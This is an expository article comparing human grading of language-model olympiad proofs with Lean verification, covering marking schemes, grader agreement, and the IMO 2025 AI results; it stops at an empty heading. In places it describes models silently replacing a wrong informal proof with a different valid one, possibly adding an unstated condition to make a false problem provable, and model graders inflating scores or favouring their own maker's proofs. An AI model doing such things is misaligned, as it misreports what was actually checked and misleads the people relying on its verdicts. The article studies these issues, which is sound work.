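# Human grading and formal verification of olympiad proofs written by language models

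## What a grader's mark and a Lean check each establish

A mathematical olympiad is a competition in which school students write full proofs for a few hard problems under exam conditions. The best known, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), has six problems over two days. Language models now attempt the same problems by writing *informal proofs*, which are proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Human graders have given some of these proofs full marks. An *accepted proof* is an informal proof that human graders gave full marks or judged correct.

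A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language with fixed rules. Much of the recent work on olympiad problems uses one called Lean. A grader's mark and a Lean check can disagree about the same mathematics. No published study appears to have checked a set of accepted olympiad proofs in Lean and reported the share that failed, so how often the two disagree on such proofs is unknown. The existing rates come from related material: student proofs, collections of proofs labelled by a machine, and problems where only the final answer counts.

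### The mark out of seven

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), each contestant receives a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem. Before the contest, the Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, approves a marking scheme. After the contest, the contestant's team leader and deputy read each script, and coordinators from the host read it independently. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

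The points form an uneven scale. In *Remarks on English*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2020) writes that a seven usually means a solved problem, a six a solution with a tiny slip that the contestant could repair, and a five a solution with a small gap or mistake that is not central to the argument. A two means a lot of genuine progress, a one means some, and a zero means only special cases and busywork. Threes and fours are rare because, as Chen (2025) explains in *Guidance for problem captains*, most marking schemes first sort scripts into "essentially solved" and "not solved", and only then adjust by a point or two, so that a contestant's total roughly tracks the number of problems solved.

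To score seven, a contestant must write what Chen calls in the earlier guide "enough to convince the grader you solved the problem". A script loses points if a student who had *not* solved the problem could have written the same words. When a script says "it is easy to see that X", the grader must decide whether the writer knows why X holds or is bluffing. A contestant may leave out routine steps and may usually cite a named theorem without proof, unless the theorem makes the problem trivial.

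This is a judgement about the writer as much as about the text, and it was built for teenagers in an exam hall. It transfers less comfortably to language models, which write "clearly" with equal fluency whether or not a reason exists. When Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, applied the seven-point scale to models' proofs, one model often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. (How reliable human marks are on such proofs is a question for measurement.)

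Marking schemes also deliberately leave some flaws unpenalized. Chen's 2025 guide reprints several schemes from the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, an online contest for American students. One geometry scheme takes nothing off for "configuration issues". A geometry proof often states that two angles are equal because they are equal in the writer's sketch, but in other diagrams that the problem allows, the points are in a different order and the angles add up to 180 degrees instead. Such a proof can still earn seven points. A number theory scheme accepts a bare citation of Mihăilescu's theorem, a deep result about consecutive perfect powers, as proof of the step that needs it. An algebra scheme is stricter and deducts one point if a contestant assumes that certain coefficients are integers when they could be fractions, even though the gap is easy to fix.

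A seven establishes that competent readers, working from an agreed scheme, believed the writer had a proof and could supply whatever the page leaves out, but not that every sentence on the page is true. What a seven establishes also depends on the contest. Chen reports that strictness about small errors varies a great deal between countries, and his blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024) describes the strict version of the scale as a past practice.

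### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language in which one can also write definitions, theorems and proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. *Formalisation* means rewriting a statement or proof in a language that a proof assistant can check, and *autoformalisation* is formalisation done by a language model.

Take a statement that nobody doubts: the sum of two even integers is even. In prose the proof is short. Write a = m + m and b = n + n. Then a + b = (m + n) + (m + n), which is even. In Lean the same thing can look like this:

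```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn]; ring⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two integers, assumes that each is even, names these assumptions `ha` and `hb`, and puts the conclusion after the last single colon. The two `obtain` lines extract the numbers m and n from the assumptions. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b, substitutes the two equations, and uses `ring`, a command that proves identities of ordinary algebra, to do the rearranging.

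Commands such as `obtain` and `ring` are *tactics*, small programs that build the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a minimal core program called the *kernel* then checks the finished proof object, step by step, against the rules of the logic. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste a user's time but should not let a false theorem through. The kernel is small enough that other people can write their own versions. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker that can verify all of Mathlib, though it runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

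*Mathlib* is the shared library of definitions and theorems on which most Lean proofs rely. It supplies the word `Even` in the example, as well as a theorem about sums of even numbers. With that theorem, the three lines of proof shrink to `ha.add hb`, and the kernel still accepts the proof. Formalising a step takes almost no work if the library covers it, but may take a great deal if it does not. The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, had taken about 20 work-years. According to the same article, Anthropic said that its Claude model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If that is typical of where autoformalisation is going, checking a page of olympiad mathematics in Lean no longer requires a specialist.

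Kernel acceptance means that the formal statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms that the file uses. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a theorem that relies on an earlier unfinished one can still look finished in the editor. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals the gap. The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and the tool rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

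Even then, the formal statement has to be the right one. The manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the first. *Faithfulness* means that a formal statement or step says the same thing as the informal one. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that a translation can compile and have a proof but still change the mathematics. The instructions for one autoformalisation system, *AIProver* (2026), try to discourage this by telling the model that a statement weakened until it became provable counts for much less, however flawless the proof.

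### Proving the theorem is not checking the proof

Even if the formal statement is faithful to the problem, "Lean verified it" can mean two different things. In a *theorem-level check*, Lean accepts some proof of the statement, whether or not it follows the informal proof. In a *proof-level check*, Lean accepts a step-by-step translation of the informal proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of how much a grader's mark and a Lean check can differ. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every real x ≥ −1. The informal proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the product is taken to be nonnegative because both factors are nonnegative on this range. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Even if the factorisation were right, the argument would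 fail, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.

Bastounis and his co-authors gave this proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. They got one. The model had found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and proved the inequality from that. In Lean such a proof needs only a few lines:

```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
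  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The theorem-level check succeeds even though the prose proof is still wrong. A proof-level check would have to put the writer's own factorisation, `(x - 1) * (x + 1)^2`, into the line that begins with `have`. `ring` would fail on that line because the two sides are not equal.

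Formalization can also replace a correct informal proof with a different one. In a companion example, the informal argument shows that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is nonnegative for a real symmetric matrix A by first changing to a basis in which A is diagonal. The Lean version skips the change of basis and uses the symmetry of A directly. Both arguments are correct, but Lean checked only the second.

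Both the usual procedure and Lean's logic allow the formal proof to differ from the informal one. The model receives a formal statement and an informal proof, revises its Lean code with the informal proof as a guide, and stops as soon as the kernel accepts the code. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, any valid proof ends the loop, so when the informal proof is wrong, the procedure encourages the model to find a different one. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, note that Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

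A proof-level check therefore needs extra conditions from outside the kernel. Mao and colleagues list five for a system that formalises Euclid's *Elements*. The pieces of the prose must together make up the whole text; each piece must contain a single assertion; each assertion and its assumptions must be formalised faithfully; the assertions must stay in their original order; and any theorem that the text cites at a step must be available before that step in the formal proof. Scripts can check the coverage, the order and the citations. In their set-up, a human expert judges whether each formal sentence means the same as the prose sentence.

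The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Their authors think perfect faithfulness is out of reach because prose leaves out steps that Lean requires, so the formal proof always contains steps that the original lacks. Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can guarantee faithful translation of mathematical text in general. Their result concerns the worst case, and it gives little reason to give up on a one-page olympiad solution, where a patient reader can compare the two versions.

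### Four combinations of verdicts

Both the grader's mark and the Lean check count here as pass or fail. Any mark below seven is a fail, including a six for a tiny slip.

| | Lean confirms | Lean does not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| **Graders accept** | Theorem-level: the statement is true, though the graders may have missed an error in the prose. Proof-level: the steps hold as translated. | A false step, a gap, an unfaithful translation, or a failure of Lean skill, library or budget. |
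| **Graders reject** | Theorem-level: a true statement with a wrong or unfinished proof. Proof-level: the graders misjudged a sound proof, or the translation supplied what they had found missing. | Most likely a bad proof. The failure in Lean could still have another cause, so it adds little to the graders' verdict unless somebody refutes a step. |

Confirming that a theorem is true is weak evidence that an olympiad script proves it correctly. In a "prove that" problem, the setters already have a proof, so the statement is known to be true. A Lean proof of the statement shows that the prover can solve the problem, but it is almost no evidence about whether the script is correct.

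The cell for proofs that graders accept and Lean does not confirm is the hardest to read, because four unrelated causes lead there.

A *false step* does not follow from the assumptions in force at that point. In an invented example, a proof where a and b may be negative contains the step "Since a² > b², we have a > b", which is false for a = −3 and b = 2. People usually have false steps in mind when they hope Lean will catch what graders missed. But some false steps are configuration issues that some marking schemes do not penalize, so not every false step in an accepted proof is a grader's oversight.

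A *gap* is a true step that the proof, as written, does not justify. Suppose a proof says, "Clearly n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every integer n." The claim is true, and an experienced grader will see why in a few seconds, but a Lean translation has to contain the reason, so someone has to supply it. Mao and colleagues concede that whether an omission is big enough to count as a gap is subjective. Automation can also hide gaps, since a strong tactic can close one without leaving any sign that the written proof had it.

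An *unfaithful translation* puts something into Lean that the writer did not say. Suppose a written proof uses (a − b) + b = a for integers, but the Lean version declares a and b as natural numbers. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and the formal step is false though the informal one is true.

The remaining cause is a *failure of Lean skill, library or budget*. The step is sound, adequately justified and correctly translated, but the model still produces no Lean proof. It may not have found the right tactics, Mathlib may lack a theorem, or time may have run out. Suppose a proof includes the step "By Feuerbach's theorem the incircle touches the nine-point circle". A grader would accept the citation, but the Lean check can fail if the library does not contain the theorem.

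A *false alarm* is a sound informal proof or step that the Lean-based check fails to confirm or marks as wrong. An unfaithful translation can cause one, as can a failure of skill, library or budget. Petrov and colleagues gave a related objection as a reason for using human graders. They argued that formal checking is too punitive, since a minor error can make it reject reasoning that is mostly correct. This is a fair objection to awarding points with Lean, but it is weaker if the aim is to find out whether a proof that already has its seven points contains an error.

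Finding the cause of a failure takes further work, because any of these causes can produce much the same error message. Mao and colleagues ran into all of this with Euclid. When their system, Pistis, gives up on a proof, they accept that the language model may not have been capable enough, the human expert may have mapped a sentence wrongly, their formal geometry may have been unable to express something, or Euclid or his translator may have made a mistake.

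When the system cannot prove a step, it tries to show that the step is wrong, either by proving its negation or by finding a concrete figure that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but violates the step. In one language model's proof that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles, the system proved in Lean that an angle the text called a right angle was not one.

Gaps are a less objective finding, because a human helped decide which omissions counted. The same work marked 52 across the first three books of the *Elements*. Two were wrong citations in the translated text. In one, the text cited the proposition on bisecting an angle where the argument needed the one on bisecting a line segment. A grader would probably have let that mistake pass.

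## How reliable the human marks are: USAMO 2025 and the Open Proof Corpus

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the last round of the American school contests, has six proof problems over two days. Within hours of the 2025 problems' release, Petrov and colleagues gave them to language models and had people mark the models' proofs.

The USAMO's organisers do not publish solutions or marking schemes, so the team gathered solutions from the mathematical community, particularly the Art of Problem Solving forums, checked them, and wrote a seven-point scheme for each problem. The four judges had each been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. After a trial run on three problems from 2024, each judge took three of the six problems, so two judges independently marked every proof. When a proof took an approach the scheme did not cover, the judges used their discretion.

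The judges did not see the models' reasoning traces, and in the first round they did not know which model had written each proof. Five models, including the four top scorers, joined later, and the team concedes that these models' proofs were not fully anonymous.

Each of eleven models attempted every problem four times. The best average total was 12.6 points out of 42, from the May version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0, and only one of their 168 attempts received a perfect score. The study therefore has more than 200 rejected proofs and very few accepted ones, so it is much better evidence about the errors graders catch than about the errors they miss.

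For each failed proof, the judges also recorded the first point where the reasoning went wrong or lacked an adequate explanation. The most common class of error was flawed logic, which includes both fallacies and unjustified leaps. Because this class mixes false steps with gaps, readers cannot tell from the counts which of these proofs contain a step that Lean could refute.

The 2025 USAMO scores are out of date. Enterprise DNA (2026) and a newsletter by Doroshenko (2026) both reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 percent, or 40 points out of 42, on the 2026 USAMO on MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47 percent. But according to Enterprise DNA, a jury of three frontier models graded the proofs, so they do not count as accepted in the sense used here.

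It is hard to know how far to discount a mark from such a jury. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade proofs using the marking scheme and a verified solution. Two of them inflated the scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human marks but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. Newer judges are better, though still lenient. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of university-level proofs. Even the strongest, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38 percent of the proofs that human experts had failed. A jury of three probably does better than one judge, but the 95 percent is not equivalent to a human verdict.

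### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a second project by much of the same team, provides many accepted proofs. It contains 5,062 proofs by six language models of 1,010 competition problems, mostly at high-school level. Thirteen judges with backgrounds like those of the USAMO graders marked the proofs as correct or incorrect, with a short reason for each mark. They marked 43 percent as correct.

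Judges for the Open Proof Corpus were instructed to mark a proof correct if it would earn at least five points out of seven. A proof could pass with a small computational mistake that was easy to fix, a missing edge case that was easy to settle, or a skipped step that needed little reasoning. It failed if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that a quick search could not find. A proof marked correct may therefore contain a false step that the judge noticed and allowed.

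The judges caught a small error that invalidated a proof by DeepSeek-R1. Let a, b and c be positive numbers with product 1. The model tried to prove that the sum of (a + b)/(a + b + 1) over the three pairs of numbers is at least 2. It correctly showed that the sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S ≥ 3. It then concluded that 3 − S/3 ≥ 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so S ≥ 3 implies that 3 − S/3 ≤ 2, which does not prove the claim.

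The claim is still true. With a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³, we have xyz = 1 and a + b + 1 = x³ + y³ + xyz ≥ xy(x + y + z), so 1/(a + b + 1) ≤ z/(x + y + z). The three such fractions add up to at most 1, so the original sum, which is 3 minus their total, is at least 2. A theorem-level check could therefore have succeeded even though a proof-level check would have stopped at the reversed sign.

The Open Proof Corpus also shows that a model can give a correct final answer without a valid proof. On 112 problems with a final answer, judges read only the solutions whose answer was right. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. These rates are for final-answer problems, where a model can guess the right number, and do not carry over to proofs that a grader has already accepted.

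The team had about a tenth of the proofs graded by two judges to check how consistent the grading was. The two judges agreed on 90.4 percent of them. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most came from errors one judge had overlooked, not from unclear instructions. Judges could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted. This probably raises the agreement figure somewhat, since judges are most likely to disagree on such proofs.

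### Where the 90.4 percent comes from

In October 2026, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave the same number, approximately 90.4 percent, as the rate of agreement in mathematics competitions with binary grading. Its reference for this leads to the Open Proof Corpus. The figure therefore describes agreement between recruited judges who read language models' proofs of competition problems, with a pass line at five points, rather than agreement between graders at competitions.

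The agreement rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who each passed 43 percent of proofs at random would still agree on about 51 percent of them (0.43² + 0.57²).

Agreement drops when annotators use the full 0 to 7 scale. Ospanov and colleagues planted errors, matched to the marking scheme, in correct USAMO 2025 solutions and had two annotators mark the resulting 48 scripts. The two marks were identical on 58 percent of the scripts and within one point of each other on 85 percent. They differed by at least two points on the remaining 15 percent, about seven scripts. The set is small, and errors that models make on their own may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones.

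### Errors that both graders miss

From the 90.4 percent, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p of about 5 percent. Both judges would then be wrong about the same proof only once in roughly 400 cases.

Everything here hangs on the word "independently". With only two possible verdicts, judges disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate of 9.6 percent therefore counts the proofs on which one judge erred, and it contains no information about the proofs on which both did. If b is the share of proofs that both get wrong, the average error rate of a judge is 4.8 percent plus b. The data set no useful upper limit on b:

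| Both judges wrong, per 1,000 proofs | Judges disagree, per 1,000 proofs | Agreement | Average error rate of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (independent errors) | 96 | 90.4% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 96 | 90.4% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 96 | 90.4% | 9.8% |

No amount of double grading would distinguish these rows. The 5 percent is close to the lowest error rate consistent with the agreement figure.

There are reasons to expect the two judges to miss the same errors. An error that is hard for one trained reader to see is usually hard for another. Where an official solution existed, both judges had it, and it may have drawn their attention to the same places. After the first several hundred proofs, the grading page also showed a list of possible issues written by o4-mini. The team checked whether the list biased the judges towards o4-mini's own verdicts and found no significant change. But if the list left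 out an error and both judges relied on the list, the agreement rate would not reveal the mistake.

Human reviewers can agree on a wrong verdict. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how models translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, reports at least three translations that a majority of human reviewers accepted but Lean showed to be unfaithful. Those were formal statements, not olympiad proofs, and three known cases are not enough to establish an error rate. Gonzalez and colleagues had two experts mark each problem where possible and brought in a third only when the two disagreed, so the third could not correct a wrong verdict that the first two shared.

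The 5 percent is also a rate per proof graded, but the share of *accepted* proofs that are wrong is more relevant. We can estimate that share roughly by assuming that judges never fail a sound proof, that they miss flaws independently with probability m, and that the proofs graded twice passed at the overall rate of 43 percent. Each judge then catches a flaw in 57 percent of all proofs. Two judges disagree when one catches a flaw and the other misses it, so 2 × 0.57 × m = 0.096, and m is about 8.4 percent. On these assumptions, a single judge wrongly passes about 5 percent of all proofs, which is about 12 percent of the proofs that the judge passes.

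The 12 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement. It would be lower if judges sometimes rejected sound proofs, and higher if they tended to miss the same flaws. "Wrong" here means wrong by the corpus's own lenient standard.

Shared errors also complicate the corpus's comparison between people and machines. On 293 test proofs, the majority of five Gemini-2.5-Pro verdicts matched the human label 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for people. If the model and the human judge both overlooked an error, the test counted the model as right.

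### Informal proofs and formal provers on the Putnam

The corpus contains one comparison with Lean. PutnamBench pairs problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, with formal statements that provers can work on directly. Dekoninck and colleagues asked general-purpose models for informal proofs of 114 of these problems. Where a problem had a final answer, they supplied it, because the formal versions contain it too. Judges accepted almost 83 percent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's proofs. The best formal prover at the time, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved less than 8 percent of PutnamBench. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the informal model solved eleven times as many problems, but they do not state that the prover's figure covers the same 114.

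The prover, a different model from Gemini, tried to find its own proof of each formal statement and usually failed. Nobody translated Gemini's proofs into Lean, so the comparison does not show that Lean confirms a tenth of what graders accept. The failures reflect the limits of one program in mid-2025 and don't tell us whether any of Gemini's accepted proofs contains an error. Comparing verdicts would require both a human mark and a proof-level check for the same written proof.

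### Experts or Lean as the ground truth

Researchers who build such tests have to decide which verdict counts as the truth, and two teams in 2026 decided in opposite ways.

Gonzalez and colleagues chose human graders for their set of 272 proof problems, which are at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 proofs by five models. A proof passes at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which allows one small oversight, such as an unexplained fact or a missing minor edge case. An isolated logical error lowers the score to 0.75, which is a fail. The pass mark comes close to separating gaps from false steps, so a pass here is stricter about false steps than a pass in the Open Proof Corpus.

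The team considered Lean early on and gave two reasons against using it. If a model translates the question into Lean itself, it may produce a valid proof of a weaker or merely similar statement, and it takes an expert to notice. Models also struggled to write Lean at this level, so the scores would have measured Lean programming instead of mathematics.

*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) supports the first worry with the example of an autoformalisation model whose published accuracy of 97 percent fell to 67 percent when a Lean expert checked its output.

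One problem in the set is false as stated, which shows what can go wrong when a question is put into formal terms. A *descent* in a permutation is a number followed by a smaller one, and an *alternating* permutation alternately rises and falls. The problem asks for a proof that the number of alternating permutations of 1 to n is the alternating sum of the numbers E(n, k), where E(n, k) counts the permutations with exactly k descents. This fails for n = 2, because one of the two permutations has no descents and the other has one. The sum is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, but alternating permutations of two numbers exist. The identity holds for odd n, up to a sign, and the experts' marking rubric gives full marks for proving that corrected version.

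Human graders could repair the question and continue grading, but a faithful formalisation of the question as printed has no proof in Lean. A model required to produce a proof might add the missing condition without saying so, and the kernel would accept the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that a proof passing the kernel does not show that the original question was correct.

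Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) used Lean in *FormalProofBench* because, they argue, both machines and human experts can miss errors in a prose proof. A plausible proof may leave out a critical case or rest on a lemma that does not exist. Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so a plausible but wrong one gets no credit. Their test has 200 graduate-level problems. An experienced Lean user wrote a formal statement of each problem, and at least one other person reviewed it against the original question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 33.5 percent of them.

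Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a model has little chance to change the question if people write and review the formal statements, as Ravi and colleagues did. People still have to use their judgement, but on 200 short statements instead of thousands of pages of proof. The complaint about Lean skill is harder to answer. When the best model fails on two problems out of three, we can't tell from the score whether it lacked the mathematics or the skill in Lean.

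Ravi's team is right that expert marks don't reflect an error that no grader notices, however many hours the experts spend.

Neither set of results can show how often accepted proofs fail, because one has human-marked written proofs without Lean checks and the other has Lean proofs without written proofs to compare them to. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which a system grades a written proof and uses Lean to check individual claims in it. A Lean result counts as strong evidence only if it concerns the same inference as the written proof and states it faithfully.

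## IMO 2025: the same problems marked by people and proved in Lean

In July 2025, four AI systems attempted the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and all four eventually solved the same five. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote informal proofs, which people marked. Systems from Harmonic and ByteDance wrote proofs in Lean. A year earlier, only formal systems had come close to gold. DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together finished one point below the cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

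The 2025 contest therefore has both human marks and Lean proofs for the same problems, which neither QEDBENCH nor FormalProofBench has. However, the marks and the Lean proofs are for different solutions.

| System | Form of the solutions | Who or what checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Informal proofs | Three former IMO medallists | 35 points out of 42 |
| DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | Informal proofs | IMO coordinators | 35 points out of 42 |
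| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean proofs; separate geometry solver | Lean; the geometry solver | Five problems |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean proofs; separate geometry engine | Lean; the geometry engine | Four problems by the deadline, a fifth later |

### Who marked the written proofs

According to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model took the exam under contest conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. Scientific American reported that three former IMO medallists graded the proofs. The model scored 35, the lowest total that earned a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. DeepMind's model also scored 35. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, both models received full credit on all five problems they solved, so graders accepted ten of their proofs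 in total.

The two sets of marks differ in official standing. Willison, a programmer who covered the announcements on his blog, quotes DeepMind's claim that IMO coordinators had certified its result, and concludes that OpenAI did not take part officially. The official marking scheme was not public, so OpenAI's three graders probably had to decide for themselves what deserved a seven.

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, qualified the official marks by saying that the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including the computing power and any human involvement (Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*). This is a serious problem for claims about what a model can do unaided. It matters much less for whether the proofs are correct, since that doesn't depend on who helped to write them.

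The difficulty of marking the proofs matters more. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along the expected lines takes little time to mark. If a proof is messy or unusual, the coordinators must work through the whole argument and, if part of it is missing, agree on how big the gap is. The post also calls the style of OpenAI's proofs weird.

Readers in the Lean community disagreed about that style. Asher (2025) opened a discussion, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, on the community's forum shortly after the announcement. Alex Meiburg, who also contributed to Aristotle, wrote there that some people found the writing efficient and unambiguous, while others would take points off a student who wrote like that. He preferred it to proofs that use "by a standard result" to cover an invalid step.

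The ten proofs had also passed the systems' own filtering before graders saw them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* credits the 2025 results partly to verification and to the choice of a final solution. Outsiders could not ask the same systems for more proofs, because neither was publicly available. The public models did much worse. Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, cites MathArena's independent test on the same six problems, where the best public model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 31 percent.

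### How the Lean proofs came about

ByteDance and Harmonic both had people translate the problems into Lean. When a problem asks the contestant to find something, the Lean statement has to include an answer, because a theorem must state a definite claim. In Problem 3, for example, "find the smallest constant c" has to become "the smallest constant is 4". Both companies had a language model propose the answer first and then put the proposed answer into the formal statement. The source of the answer matters because, according to the coordinator's post, including the number 6 in a prompt for Problem 4 would be cheating.

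Translating a problem into Lean by hand does not guarantee a faithful formal statement. Before the contest, Aristotle worked through several chapters of the Lean version of mathematician Terence Tao's real analysis textbook and found four exercises that were false as written. One asked for a proof that 3 is not an isolated point of the set consisting of the interval from 1 to 2 and the point 3, but it is isolated because every other point in the set is at least 1 away. Even an expert's formal statement can be wrong in a way that someone reading only the prose would never notice. The risk is small for five short olympiad problems, and Harmonic published its formal statements with the proofs, so anyone can compare them with the originals.

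*Seed-Prover*, by Luoxin Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes ByteDance's procedure. For the hardest problems, a model first proposes thousands of conjectures about the problem without committing to a method. If the problem is about an unknown function, it might conjecture that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. The prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, keeps the proved ones as lemmas (smaller results that help prove the main one), and uses several hundred of the most promising in its attempts at the full proof. This can take days. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this full search, while Problem 5 needed only a lighter version. The proof of Problem 1 came after the 18 July deadline.

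A refuted conjecture in that process is weak evidence about errors in written proofs, because the conjectures were guesses made before there was any proof. Aristotle is more informative about such errors because it starts from an informal proof.

### From draft to Lean proof in Aristotle

Achim, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, describe a loop in which a language model drafts the mathematics and a search program tries to prove the pieces in Lean:

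1. A person translates the problem's statement into Lean. This is the only formalisation that people do.
2. A language model writes an informal proof.
3. The model rewrites the proof as a sequence of lemmas, each with a very short proof that may use the earlier ones.
4. The model formalises the *statements* of the lemmas, without their proofs. Lean reports any errors in the code, and the model corrects them.
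5. The search program tries to prove each lemma in Lean, and then the theorem itself with the proved lemmas at hand.
6. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives the list of lemmas with each marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved ones, adds new ones, and the loop returns to step 4.

The search in step 5 works on *goals*, the statements that remain to be proved. A tactic may close a goal or replace it with several new ones. The program needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it must prove every new goal that the tactic creates. The program also tries to prove the negation of a goal, so it can sometimes show that a lemma is false instead of running out of time.

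For the IMO, Harmonic ran many copies of this loop in parallel, each with its own drafts, using a model with over 200 billion parameters. When a problem stayed unsolved, the team retrained the model on the search's attempts and tried again. Finally, the search writes each finished proof to a self-contained Lean file and checks it for kernel errors and which axioms it uses.

During training, Harmonic used a model to judge whether formal proofs were faithful to informal ones and discarded those that were not. At the contest, any complete proof of the statement was enough, so the check establishes only that the statement was proved, whether or not the formal proof matches an informal one.

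#### What the failed lemmas say about the drafts

If Lean cannot prove a lemma, the draft may have been wrong at that point. Achim and colleagues report no count of failed lemmas, and a count alone would be hard to interpret because attempts fail for different reasons. They write that the draft's strategy may be unworkable, or that it may be sound but its lemmas too large for the search to prove in one go. They also found that a typical run had both gaps in the informal proof and errors in the formal statements, so a lemma may have been mistranslated. Disproved lemmas would be the most useful ones to count, because a person could then check whether the draft or the translation was wrong in each case.

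"Typically" describes how often gaps appeared in raw drafts that no grader had seen, not in the ten proofs that OpenAI and DeepMind chose to submit.

Achim and colleagues describe one flawed draft in detail. Problem 4 concerns an infinite sequence of positive integers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term (a proper divisor of a number is any divisor except the number itself). The contestant has to find every possible starting value. One is 6, because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the sequence stays at 6. A sequence cannot start at 15, because the next term would be 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, which has only two proper divisors.

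Aristotle's draft reached a case in which one term is smaller than the term before it. It inferred that the sequence was strictly decreasing from then on, and that an infinite sequence of positive integers could do this only by eventually becoming constant. Here the draft mixed up three properties:

- A sequence can fall once and then rise, as in 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, and so on.
- A sequence that never rises must eventually become constant, as in 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, and so on.
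- A *strictly* decreasing sequence of positive integers can't become constant. It has to run out, so it can't be infinite.

The last sentence of the argument is therefore false as written. A grader might excuse it as a slip of wording or take off a point, depending on how strict they were. No grader saw the argument, so it cannot count as an accepted proof that failed.

The formalisation kept the draft's main idea and corrected its reasoning. The comments in the finished Lean file also give the corrected argument, so someone who reads only that file would not learn that the draft was wrong. If Harmonic had recorded each such repair, it would have had some of the missing data on how informal proofs fail.

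#### How far the Lean proofs stray from prose

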